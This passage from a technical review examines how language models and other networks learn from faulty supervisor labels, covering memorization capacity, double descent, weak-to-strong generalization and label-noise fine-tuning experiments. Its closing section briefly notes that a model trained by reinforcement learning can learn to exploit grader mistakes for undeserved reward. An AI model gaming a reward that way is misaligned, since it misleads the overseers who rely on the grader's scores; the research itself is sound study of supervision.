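| Chatbot conversations | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times as much |
| Web text | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times as much |

However, the amounts were small. A model with 1.4 billion parameters memorized 0.015% of the web sequences and 4.6% of a collection of emails, the highest rate among six datasets. Repetition made a large difference, as memorized sequences usually shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than sequences that had looked equally easy to learn. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization in pretrained models rises with both model size and duplication.

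Random labeling errors aren't repeated across examples, so a student that sees each example once should memorize few of them, even if it is large. Several passes over the data are riskier. *Democratizing AI*, a 2025 study of large-scale training, tested how many documents Llama models could reproduce exactly after six passes. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of them, while two 70-billion-parameter models memorized 47% and 67%. A 405-billion-parameter model memorized more slowly than these two, probably because every model used the same training settings. A number of passes that is safe for a small student may therefore be too many for a large one.

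### Why storage space is rarely the limit

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random token sequences to measure how much they can store. These sequences follow no rule, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The amount it has memorized is the number of bits it saves in encoding them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method on LoRA and found 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates a much lower capacity, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for small transformers trained on random labels.

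Even the lowest figure leaves plenty of room for a supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a random 20% of 100,000 examples on a task with two answers. A student that knows the right answers only has to store which labels are wrong. With e = 0.2, this takes

100,000 × (−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)) = 72,000 bits

Tan and colleagues fitted a LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, to every linear layer of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which gave 550,000 trainable parameters. At the 2.2 bits per parameter that they measured, the correction can hold 1.2 million bits, about 17 times the amount needed to memorize the mistakes. At 0.78 bits per parameter, it can still hold about six times the amount needed. Limited capacity is therefore an unlikely reason for a language model to ignore wrong labels, even when the developer uses LoRA.

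Training time is a more plausible limit. Tan and colleagues measured capacity by training for 16,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step, on a set of 3,200 sequences, so the model saw each sequence about 320 times. Fine-tuning for one or two epochs would use only a small part of that capacity.

### Student size in the weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues counted how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors on test inputs. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, on the language datasets and the preference data. This surprised the researchers because the larger students had more capacity to fit those errors and, according to the main text, trained without early stopping.

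No student had trained on the test inputs, so these figures measure imitation rather than memorization. A larger student could have memorized more of the wrong labels in its training set and still repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs.

Lower agreement also doesn't mean that larger students resist imitation better. The effect of student size on PGR depended on the task. PGR rose with student size on the language datasets and stayed low at every size on the preference data. On chess, PGR fell as student size increased under the same supervisor, and the students' accuracy leveled off.

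A simple calculation shows how agreement can fall in all three cases. Let A be the share of the supervisor's mistakes on which the student is also wrong, and B the same share for a copy trained on correct labels. If both are right wherever the supervisor is right, then

PGR = (1 − A) / (1 − B)

The numbers below are invented to match the three patterns:

| Pattern | Student | B | A | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
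| PGR rises | Small | 70% | 80% | 0.67 |
| PGR rises | Large | 30% | 40% | 0.86 |
| PGR falls | Small | 70% | 80% | 0.67 |
| PGR falls | Large | 30% | 60% | 0.57 |
| PGR stays low | Small | 80% | 98% | 0.10 |
| PGR stays low | Large | 60% | 96% | 0.10 |

The large student repeats fewer mistakes in every case, partly because it would make fewer of them even with correct labels. PGR accounts for this, so its rise on the language datasets suggests that larger students there kept more of what they could have got right. On chess, larger students kept less, although they were more capable to begin with.

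Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by increasing model size in steps. The supervisor labeled data for a slightly larger model, which labeled data for a second, larger model, which then labeled data for the final student. PGR rose, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept increasing with student size instead of leveling off. In preliminary tests, the same method produced only small gains on the language datasets and none on the preference data.

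### The size at which random errors do the most harm

A network that can only just fit its training labels can have higher test error than both smaller and larger ones. This pattern, called double descent, also appeared in modular arithmetic. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with random errors in some labels. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the point where the network could fit every label, and then fell again. The peak moved to larger networks with more wrong labels, more training examples or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images), all of which make the training set harder to fit. Without added label errors, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100.

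Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n examples with d independent, normally distributed features, and labels that contain random noise of variance σ². Among the weights that fit the labels best, choose the smallest. On new inputs, the noise then adds this much expected squared error:

σ²d / (n − d − 1) if d is below n − 1

σ²n / (d − n − 1) if d is above n + 1

With 100 examples and σ² = 1:

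| Features d | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When the number of features d is close to the number of examples n, almost no choice of weights fits the labels, and any weights that do are very large. With many more features than examples, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across the features. The table covers only the effect of noise, but a model with too many features and too few examples also fails to learn part of the true relationship.

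Regularization can remove the peak. Near d = n, the training inputs hardly vary along some direction, whose strength γ (a singular value of the data) is close to zero. Without a penalty, the noise adds σ²/γ² in that direction. With a ridge penalty λ, it adds

σ²γ² / (γ² + λ)²

which never exceeds σ²/(4λ). Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved for some linear models that, with the best penalty, test error never rises as the model or the dataset grows. Their experiments with convolutional networks showed the same pattern. They also constructed a case in which more data hurts even with the best penalty.

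Without careful regularization, extra data can shift the peak in test error to the size of the model that the developer is using. In the 2019 experiments, a translation model of a certain size did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

These results matter most for small networks trained until they fit their labels. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues relate the peak to the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, which depends on training time as well as network size. A language model fine-tuned for an epoch or two rarely comes close to fitting every random error, so it is probably far from the peak. The researchers added only random errors. If errors follow a rule, a larger network that has learned the rule will make the same kind of error on new inputs, and there is no reason to expect test error to fall a second time.

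Even well past the peak, memorized errors cause some mistakes on similar inputs. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that large convolutional networks predicted the wrong label throughout a wide neighborhood of each mislabeled image. A student with high average accuracy may therefore still misjudge an invoice that closely resembles a mislabeled one.

### From guessing to near-perfect accuracy

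Benign overfitting is also possible when the errors come from a weaker model. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves this for linear classifiers with more features than training examples. The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels m more inputs to train the student. Each model uses the smallest weights that fit all its training labels.

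The correct answer depends on the sign of one feature, which belongs to a small group of high-variance features among a great many low-variance ones. The group stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The student also has every feature the supervisor has, so it could copy the supervisor exactly.

If λ is the ratio of true signal to everything else in a classifier's output, its accuracy is

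1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

This gives 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. In Wu and Sahai's setting, the supervisor's λ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so its labels become barely more accurate than coin tosses. But the labels all carry the same weak signal about the truth. The student's fit accumulates this signal in the high-variance feature, while the supervisor's errors spread over many low-variance ones. With enough labels, the student's λ grows without limit.

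The theorem says how many labels are enough. Let the student have n^p features, n^r of them with high variance, and let those account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. Write q_w and r_w for the supervisor's values, and m = n^u for the number of weak labels. As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if

u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and 50% if u is below that threshold. For example, with p = 3, q = 1.2 and r = 0.2 for the student, and q_w = 1.8 and r_w = 0.2 for the supervisor, the threshold is u = 1.2. For n = 1,000, this is about 4,000 weak labels, ignoring constant factors. The theorem stops applying at u = 1.4, or about 16,000 labels.

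The switch is sharp only in the limit. In simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually as the number of weak labels increased. The switch also requires the truth to line up exactly with the high-variance features. Otherwise, Wu and Sahai expect accuracy to move from one intermediate level to another.

The supervisor's errors in this setting are a fixed function of the input, so the student could learn them. They do little harm because they lie mostly in directions that the student's features hardly emphasize. Wu and Sahai expect a student to imitate the errors if they lie in a direction of intermediate strength and the student has enough labels, or if the labels far outnumber the student's features. They prove neither claim, but both agree with the experiments of Oh and colleagues, in which a student with abundant data began to unlearn correct answers on points that the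 supervisor got wrong. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that a student will avoid a prominent error, such as a preference for longer replies.

Benign overfitting is also not a reason to fit every label. Farné and colleagues point out that a model that fits all its labels may predict new inputs well but still do better with some regularization.

### How many passes memorization takes

One might expect a larger dataset to dilute each wrong label, so that the student needs more passes to memorize it. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the opposite. They trained convolutional networks on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels, with random labels, or with random pixels in place of the images. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy fell as the dataset grew, and followed

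passes = a + b/n

In runs with a fixed batch size and learning rate, b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. Taking b as 75,000 gives these values:

| Training data | a | Passes with 3,125 images | Passes with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

The cause is unknown, but the formula suggests one. Multiplying it by n gives a × n + b image presentations. With 108 images per batch, b is about 700 training steps. The network may need roughly that many steps to get started, whatever the data, and then a fixed number of presentations per image. In a larger dataset, the start-up steps are a smaller fraction of a pass.

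Attri and Guth ran each setting only once, and the results depended on the training method. When they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, networks trained on random pixels lost the advantage at the larger sizes, and some failed to memorize the data within 100 epochs. But the main result suggests that if a developer adds data and keeps the same number of epochs, the student may memorize a larger share of the wrong labels, as long as it has the capacity to fit them. In these runs, networks took about three times as many epochs to learn the full set of random labels as the true ones, which leaves time to stop training in between.

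For these small networks, the width needed to memorize random labels grew roughly as n^0.4, where n is the number of images. Memorizing labels for 16 times as many images therefore required a network about three times as wide, with roughly nine times as many weights.

Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting weights. The networks gave the same answers on the training images but different answers on new ones. If the effect of memorized errors on a student's predictions also varies with its starting weights, averaging several students trained from different starting weights should cancel part of the damage. Averaging would not help with imitation, because all the students would learn the same rule.

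### Why larger students might imitate less

Larger pretrained models may repeat fewer mistakes because they already know more of the right answers. Burns and colleagues gave their models five correctly labeled examples in a prompt, with no fine-tuning, on seven language tasks. Most models did poorly, but the largest came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many tasks. Labels can be quite inaccurate and still work if they only have to bring out what a model already knows. On the preference data, training students on the replies without preference labels raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling models got the same extra training.

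The supervisor's mistakes may also be hard to simulate, because a small model's errors could depend on quirks that have no simple counterpart in a larger model's features. Burns and colleagues lean toward this explanation, and cite earlier research in which models had difficulty matching another model's predictions despite having enough capacity. Their SciQ experiment also supports it by testing the opposite case, in which the supervisor's mistakes were easy for the student to copy.

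Limited data probably contributes too, since any of these students should learn to imitate its supervisor if given unlimited labels. The early peak in accuracy on the preference data suggests that the advantage of much stronger students began to shrink within one epoch. The experiments don't separate these three explanations. Separating them would require varying the number of labels and the source of the errors independently of student size.

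The difference matters when the supervisor is a person, because human mistakes may be easy to simulate, a concern Burns and colleagues raise under the name "imitation saliency." Larger students may then imitate more of these mistakes, since larger models usually predict people better. Their prior knowledge could reduce imitation or increase it, because a larger model can produce more right answers but can also predict more human mistakes. When a label is wrong, training rewards the model for predicting the mistake.

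A shortage of labels would protect such a student much less. Suppose it already represents two rules, "give the true answer" and "give the annotator's answer", and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the first. The annotator always follows the second rule, and the student assigns a 10% chance to any label departing from the rule it is considering. Each example on which the rules differ then shifts the odds by a factor of 9 toward the annotator. Since ln 1,000 / ln 9 is about 3.1, four such examples are enough to reverse the odds. That takes about 20 labels if the annotator is wrong on 20% of inputs, and about 400 if the annotator is wrong on 1%. Gradient descent doesn't compare rules this exactly, so real numbers will be larger, but a student that already has a good model of the annotator has far less to learn than one that must discover the annotator's habits from the labels.

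### What to choose for each kind of mistake

If the errors are random, a large student and a large dataset are both good choices, provided the student makes only a few passes over the data. On a task with two answers, an error rate of e multiplies the average signal in a label by 1 − 2e, so the student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would if they were all correct. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. At low error rates, collecting more labels is often cheaper than checking the existing ones.

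A developer who trains a small network to completion on labels that contain a supervisor's errors should avoid sizes that are only just large enough to fit them. A much wider network, well-tuned weight decay and early stopping can each help. After adding a lot of data, the developer should compare sizes again, because the size at which test error peaks may have changed.

When a weaker model supplies the labels, a larger student is a reasonable default if it already does the task well when prompted. The developer can test this by training students of two sizes on 10%, 30% and 100% of the labels and scoring them on a trusted set. The most useful score is accuracy on the items the supervisor got wrong. If that accuracy falls as the number of labels grows, the student has begun to imitate the supervisor's errors, and a smaller share of the labels will give a better model. If accuracy stops improving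 with student size, as it did on chess, the developer can try moving up through intermediate sizes.

Many human errors may follow a rule that the student can easily represent. If they do, neither a larger student nor more labels from the same supervisor will solve the problem. The developer should use only as many of the supervisor's labels as the student needs to learn the task, and spend the rest of the budget on correcting the wrong ones. Suppose an annotator has mislabeled 400 of 500 fraudulent invoices from one vendor. If the annotator labels 500 more in the same way, 800 of 1,000 will be wrong. If an expert instead corrects 300 of the 400 wrong labels, only 100 of 500 will be wrong, and the correct label will be the most common one.

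## What carries over to supervised fine-tuning of language models

Much of the evidence that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones comes from image classifiers that started from random weights and trained for dozens of epochs on labels with random errors. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a pretrained language model on example answers, usually for one to three epochs. Random errors are less dangerous here, but predictable errors are more common, and the student can still learn them quickly.

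### How fine-tuning differs

| Feature of fine-tuning | Effect on random errors | Effect on predictable errors |
|---|---|---|
| The student has pretrained knowledge | Usually protects, because the student can already use the features that correct labels share | Protects if the student knows the right answer, but speeds up imitation if it already represents the supervisor's rule |
| Training lasts one to three epochs | Protects, because memorization usually takes more passes | Protects little, because one pass can be enough for imitation |
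| The loss covers every token of an answer | Protects if most of the answer is sound | Protects little if the same mistake recurs across answers |
| Errors are seldom random | Makes this kind less common | Makes this kind more common |

Baygorrea and Gomes's digit classifier began memorizing around epochs 10 to 12, long after most fine-tuning runs end. That number doesn't transfer exactly, since larger models memorize in fewer passes. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reproduce the reversed order Liu and Lu saw in modular addition, because it uses small batches and starts from pretrained features.

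The third difference applies when the supervisor writes out whole answers. Suppose the supervisor writes a 150-token solution to a word problem, miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112 instead of 102, and then adds 30 to get a final answer of 142. During training, the student predicts each token from the supervisor's earlier tokens, not from its own. Since 112 + 30 is 142, the final answer correctly follows from the earlier tokens, and only the 112 trains the student to make a mistake.

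That wrong number still affects training more than its length suggests. If it is a single token to which the student gives a probability of 0.01, its pull is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the student gives the other 149 tokens an average probability of 0.95, their combined pull is 149 × 0.05 = 7.45. The wrong number therefore accounts for about 12% of the total pull, whereas a wrong one-word label accounts for all of it. This may be why the student models in Shi and colleagues' experiments beat their supervisor on grade-school mathematics only when the supervisor wrote out its reasoning.

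The protection depends on the supervisor's mistakes varying from one solution to the next. If a supervisor always uses the same wrong formula, the same wrong tokens appear in the same kind of place, and the student can learn the formula.

### A plateau before memorization

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT to find names of people, places and organizations in news articles, after shuffling up to half of the training labels at random. Performance on validation data rose quickly as BERT learned the task, then stayed almost level for several epochs. During this plateau, BERT matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would. It started to memorize them only after the plateau, and validation performance fell. With 30% of the labels shuffled, performance on the plateau was 0.9% lower than with correct labels.

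Two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same phases. The plateau was shorter when more labels were wrong. It was missing in a BERT model trained from random weights, so pretraining seems to cause it. But an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet began memorizing wrong labels as soon as fine-tuning started, so not every kind of pretraining has this effect.

The plateau also makes random errors easy to find. After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into two groups by their loss. Between 92% and 99% of the labels in the high-loss group were wrong, and the group contained 96% to 97% of all the wrong labels. Splitting by loss would work less well on the keyword labels that Zhu and colleagues used, where BERT's losses on right and wrong labels overlapped much more.

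BERT's resistance to errors also made it worse at learning rare classes. It began to predict a rare class only when at least 25 training sentences contained it, and performance leveled off at around 100. On biomedical text, the minimum was nearly 50. A model that ignores isolated wrong labels may therefore also ignore isolated correct ones, as the image classifiers did.

The small transformers that Du and colleagues trained from scratch still computed parts of the right answer after memorizing a wrong one. In pretrained models, this varies with the task. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) fine-tuned models such as BERT and Pythia on partly wrong labels, then used probes to predict labels from each layer. For some tasks, including classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, probes on earlier layers recovered the original label better than the wrong one. The layer at which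 the wrong label took over varied widely between tasks, so a developer can't assume that the correct answer is still recoverable from inside a fine-tuned model.

### Flipped labels in GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports much larger losses than the BERT experiments. In one task, the models learned to generate the word "positive" or "negative" for Yelp reviews. They trained for three epochs on 10,000 reviews, some with flipped labels, then classified 1,000 correctly labeled ones.

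| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

These figures come from single runs. Llama-2 appears to improve by only one point with 30% of labels flipped, and the size of the test set alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points. In this task, only Llama-2 with 40% of labels flipped was run more than once. Three further runs scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, so the effect of the same share of wrong labels ranged from no harm to a very large drop in score.

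A score of 27.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model generates its answer as text, and anything other than the right label counts as wrong, so the model in the failed run may have sometimes answered in the wrong format. Llama-2 scored only 1.1% before fine-tuning, probably for the same reason.

The narrow majority of correct labels may explain the instability. With 40% of labels flipped, shared features alone favor the true label with log-odds of only ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, compared with 1.39 when 20% are flipped. With a margin this small, the order of the examples or a few memorized reviews could change many answers.

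Which labels were flipped also mattered. GPT-2's 75.5% test accuracy came from flipping labels selected for their influence on the model, while flipping random labels gave 82.3%. LoRA offered no protection here, reaching 73.9%, slightly below full fine-tuning. The experiments measured test accuracy and changes inside the models, but not how often the models repeated the flipped labels in training, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from memorization.

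Wrong answers did much less harm in English-to-French translation, where the team replaced some of the reference translations with unrelated French sentences. Even with 40% replaced and ten epochs of training, Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. Each wrong translation was different, so no single wrong answer competed with the right one, whereas every wrong label in the sentiment task was the same word.

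Question answering doesn't fit this explanation as well. Its wrong answers were also varied, yet Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 when 30% of the answers were wrong. The score was higher, at 73.9, when 40% were wrong, which is another sign that one run per setting is too few. In contrast to wrong labels, typing errors in the reviews changed sentiment accuracy by less than half a point in every model, so a limited budget is better spent on correcting labels before cleaning up inputs.

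### Accuracy before memorization

A student that writes out solutions can reach a correct answer without copying the supervisor's wording, so solving a problem can be distinguished from memorizing its solution. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems for one to six epochs. They counted a solution as memorized once its perplexity fell below a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and equals 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty.

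For each training problem, the team recorded the best accuracy the student's own attempts reached before it memorized the solution, or its current accuracy if that was lower. Suppose a student solves problem A in 60% of attempts after the first epoch and 80% after the second, then memorizes the solution in the third. It solves problem B in 10% of attempts after each of the first two epochs, then memorizes that solution too. Its final accuracy on both problems is 100%, but its accuracy before memorization is 80% on A and 10% on B.

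The average of this measure over the training set closely matched test accuracy, with R² between 0.88 and 0.97 across the two models and two datasets. Final training accuracy was a much poorer predictor. The measure also identified fragile answers. When Kang and colleagues made the student begin its solution with a phrase absent from the training solution, such as "We know that", accuracy dropped sharply on problems like B.

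The match may be somewhat weaker on a new task, because the team tuned the threshold for each model and dataset. More importantly, the training data were standard solutions with no added errors. If a faulty supervisor writes the solutions, the same calculation measures how often the student reaches the supervisor's answer before copying its wording. A wrong answer that follows from a simple rule could score high, because the student can learn the rule and reach that answer in its own words.

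Kang and colleagues also found that collecting more training problems like those with low scores made learning 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as collecting problems at random. With a faulty supervisor, however, this could lead the developer to request more labels on the kinds of problems the supervisor gets wrong, because mislabeled problems will also score low. A student that knows the right answer to a mislabeled problem will rarely produce the wrong one before memorizing it. It would be better to use the low scores to choose which solutions experts should check.

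### Training on flawed reasoning

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trained students directly on solutions that contained errors. The supervisor, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B, wrote the solutions and was larger and more capable than the students. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on competition mathematics after training on different sets of solutions. For the bottom four rows, the team asked the supervisor for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had correct final answers.

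| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by people, correct | 17% |
| Written by the model, correct final answer | 23% |
| Written by the model, wrong final answer | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

Model-written solutions with wrong final answers did as well as correct ones written by people, but the two sets also differ in style. The student predicted the model's text more easily, with an initial loss of 0.58 compared with 0.86 for the human text. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%.

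Comparing the model's own correct and wrong solutions shows the effect of correctness more clearly. On competition mathematics, the student scored 4 points lower after training on solutions with wrong final answers than after training on correct ones. Grade-school problems showed no such drop, with accuracies of 40% for wrong answers and 38% for correct ones, although that comparison used only 594 training examples. The drop was largest on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number from a few given numbers. Three students scored 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

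Small differences in the table mean little. The test had 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. Each figure is also the highest test accuracy reached during training, and a developer with only faulty labels couldn't choose a checkpoint by its test accuracy.

Solutions with wrong final answers often contain mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions in which the 27-billion-parameter model got the wrong answer and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. These findings fit the token calculation above, as does the steady decline in accuracy when whole solutions were flawed. A trusted set for written solutions should therefore record whether the reasoning is valid. Otherwise, a developer could discard useful solutions and keep some that reach the right answer by luck.

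Fine-tuning on written reasoning may also help a model learn from faulty feedback later. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that a small Llama model had to be fine-tuned on explicit reasoning before it could benefit from reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards.

### What pretraining contributes

Yao and colleagues found that only later pretraining checkpoints beat their supervisor. They tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia and 317 of OLMo. At each checkpoint, they froze the model, added a linear output layer, and trained that layer for one epoch on labels from a supervisor with about a billion parameters. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful.

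The Pythia checkpoints that failed were roughly the first 15. Once students overtook the supervisor, they kept improving for a while with more pretraining, then leveled off with some fluctuation.

Yao and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified model in which the right answer depends on a single direction in the input. Pretraining finds the most prominent direction in the data. If this is close enough to the true one, training on the supervisor's labels moves the student closer still. If it is too far away, random variation between examples drowns out the useful signal. The team proves that, under these conditions, the student's expected squared distance from the truth after long training is at most about

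7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ is the step size, G bounds the random variation in each step, μ is the strength of the pull that correct labels would exert toward the truth, and φ bounds the average gap between the supervisor's pull and that of correct labels. A lower learning rate shrinks the first term. The second depends on the supervisor's systematic errors, so more labels of the same quality don't reduce it. If φ is 5% of μ, the second term alone allows the student to end up about 4 degrees from the true direction. Halving φ halves that angle.

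The cause of the leveling off is less certain in the experiments on real models. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the supervisor's errors, but students trained on correct labels might also stop improving once further pretraining adds little to the features the task needs. The frozen features also limited how well the students could copy their supervisor, so the results may be too optimistic for full fine-tuning.

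The experiments suggest that a developer could estimate a student's accuracy before fine-tuning by training a linear probe on a small set of checked labels. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, a linear probe's accuracy at each checkpoint predicted the student's later accuracy with an R² of about 0.90, better than the pretraining loss did. This correlation compares checkpoints of one model, though, and both accuracies rise with pretraining, so the probe may be less reliable for choosing between different models.

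*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) describes how faulty labels could bring out a feature that pretraining has only partly identified. In its two-layer networks, inputs have d dimensions, but the student starts with the relevant direction already narrowed to a smaller space of s dimensions. The supervisor's labels only have to identify the direction within that space, so the number of training steps grows roughly as s^1.5 and doesn't depend on d.

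In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, many of the student's units reached an alignment of about 0.95 out of 1 with the true direction within 10,000 steps. Units trained on correct labels with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions had not converged after 20 million steps. The two methods also used different inputs, and only the first transformed the labels in a way that strengthens the signal, so this comparison doesn't show that a weak supervisor's labels are better than correct ones.

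The theory explains how a few imperfect labels can be enough, but not why a student would correct its supervisor. The supervisor must already be close to the truth, and its error limits the accuracy the theorem guarantees for the student. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it learns the new task while keeping other abilities the supervisor never had. They also prove that these abilities survive if training stops once the student has learned the task, which is a separate reason to stop early. Their results cover synthetic data and networks far simpler than language models.

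### Results on newer models

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested students from two newer families of open models, Qwen3 and OLMo2, on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The supervisors were the smallest model in each family, Qwen3 0.6B (52.6% accurate) and OLMo2 1B (43.1% accurate). All the students trained with LoRA.

The table includes each student's accuracy before fine-tuning, which PGR leaves out. "Share of gain" is the improvement from the supervisor's labels divided by the improvement from the same number of correct labels.

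| Student | Before fine-tuning | Supervisor's labels | Correct labels | Share of gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 87% | 0.97 |
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% | 0.85 |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% | 0.83 |

OLMo2 13B gained less than a point of accuracy from fine-tuning on faulty labels, because it was already 31 points more accurate than its supervisor. Its PGR was still 0.83, and would have been 0.81 with no fine-tuning. When the student can already do the task, PGR mostly measures what it knew beforehand, and the share of gain is more informative.

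Some of the improvement probably comes from learning how to answer this type of question. Qwen3 0.6B improved from 52.6% to 59.2% after training on its own labels, which could hardly have taught it new facts. Labels can help in this way even when many are wrong.

The best results came from filtering the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained it on a different dataset that had correct labels, then kept only the answers it rated most likely to be correct. OLMo2 13B reached 80.9% with these labels, compared with 75.1% when they selected labels by the supervisor's confidence. In six of the eight pairings of supervisor and student, training on the filtered labels worked at least as well as training on correct ones, within the precision of the tests.

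For the Qwen3 supervisor, about 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The students avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes because they never saw them. This is a more dependable protection than hoping they would learn the correct labels first. The filter became less reliable when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs access to the supervisor's activations, so it can't check labels written by people.

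### Which recommendations hold for language models

The experiments with BERT support early stopping against random errors, but they show that the exact stopping point matters less than for image classifiers. A run of one to three epochs will often end before memorization begins. The main exception is a task with few possible answers and a narrow majority of correct labels, where the Llama-2 runs show that short training can still fail badly. Repeating such a run with another random seed is a sensible precaution.

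For predictable errors, the best evidence for early stopping in language models still comes from the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, in which accuracy on preference data could peak within the first epoch. The comparison of Qwen3 and OLMo2 students doesn't show whether earlier checkpoints would have been better. Choosing a checkpoint on a trusted set is still good advice, because the reasons for it don't depend on the type of network. Label Wave, which stops training when the student's predictions become less stable, is untested on language models that train for one to three epochs.

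The case for LoRA, weight decay and dropout is weaker for language models than for small models trained for many epochs, because short fine-tuning runs leave less memorization to prevent. In the GPT-2 test, LoRA did no better than full fine-tuning. It is still a good way to save memory, but developers shouldn't rely on it to keep a model from learning its supervisor's mistakes.

Losses that use the student's own predictions have mixed support. The confidence loss helped the largest students in 2023, but the gain in EleutherAI's replication with smaller models was not statistically significant. Yao and colleagues' results suggest why such a loss needs a student that already represents the task well. Early-learning regularization has had good results on images but has not been tested for fine-tuning large language models. Filtering has the strongest support on newer models, as long as the filter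 estimates whether a label is correct. Selecting by loss works for random errors, while selecting by the supervisor's confidence added little for Qwen3 and OLMo2.

The recommendation to prefer a larger student needs a condition. Larger students were more accurate in both families, but they didn't always benefit more from the supervisor's labels. In Qwen3, the share of gain ranged from 71% to 87% with no clear trend by size, while in OLMo2 it fell from 91% for the smallest student to 12% for the largest. A developer should therefore score the student on a trusted set before and after fine-tuning. If the supervisor's labels add as little as they did for OLMo2 13B, better labels are likely to help more than a larger model. The effect of adding more labels is untested here, since every student in a comparison trained on the same number of examples.

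## Preference training and reinforcement learning with a faulty grader

Developers also train language models by having a person or another model compare two answers, or score one. In preference training, the supervisor makes the comparisons before training starts, so the training data contains a fixed set of mistakes, as it does with labels. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own training examples and a grader scores them. The student's answers can trigger grading mistakes that nobody knew about, and the student can then learn to repeat whatever earned the undeserved reward.

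### Learning from comparisons

The usual loss for comparisons comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a score r. The probability that the supervisor prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply))

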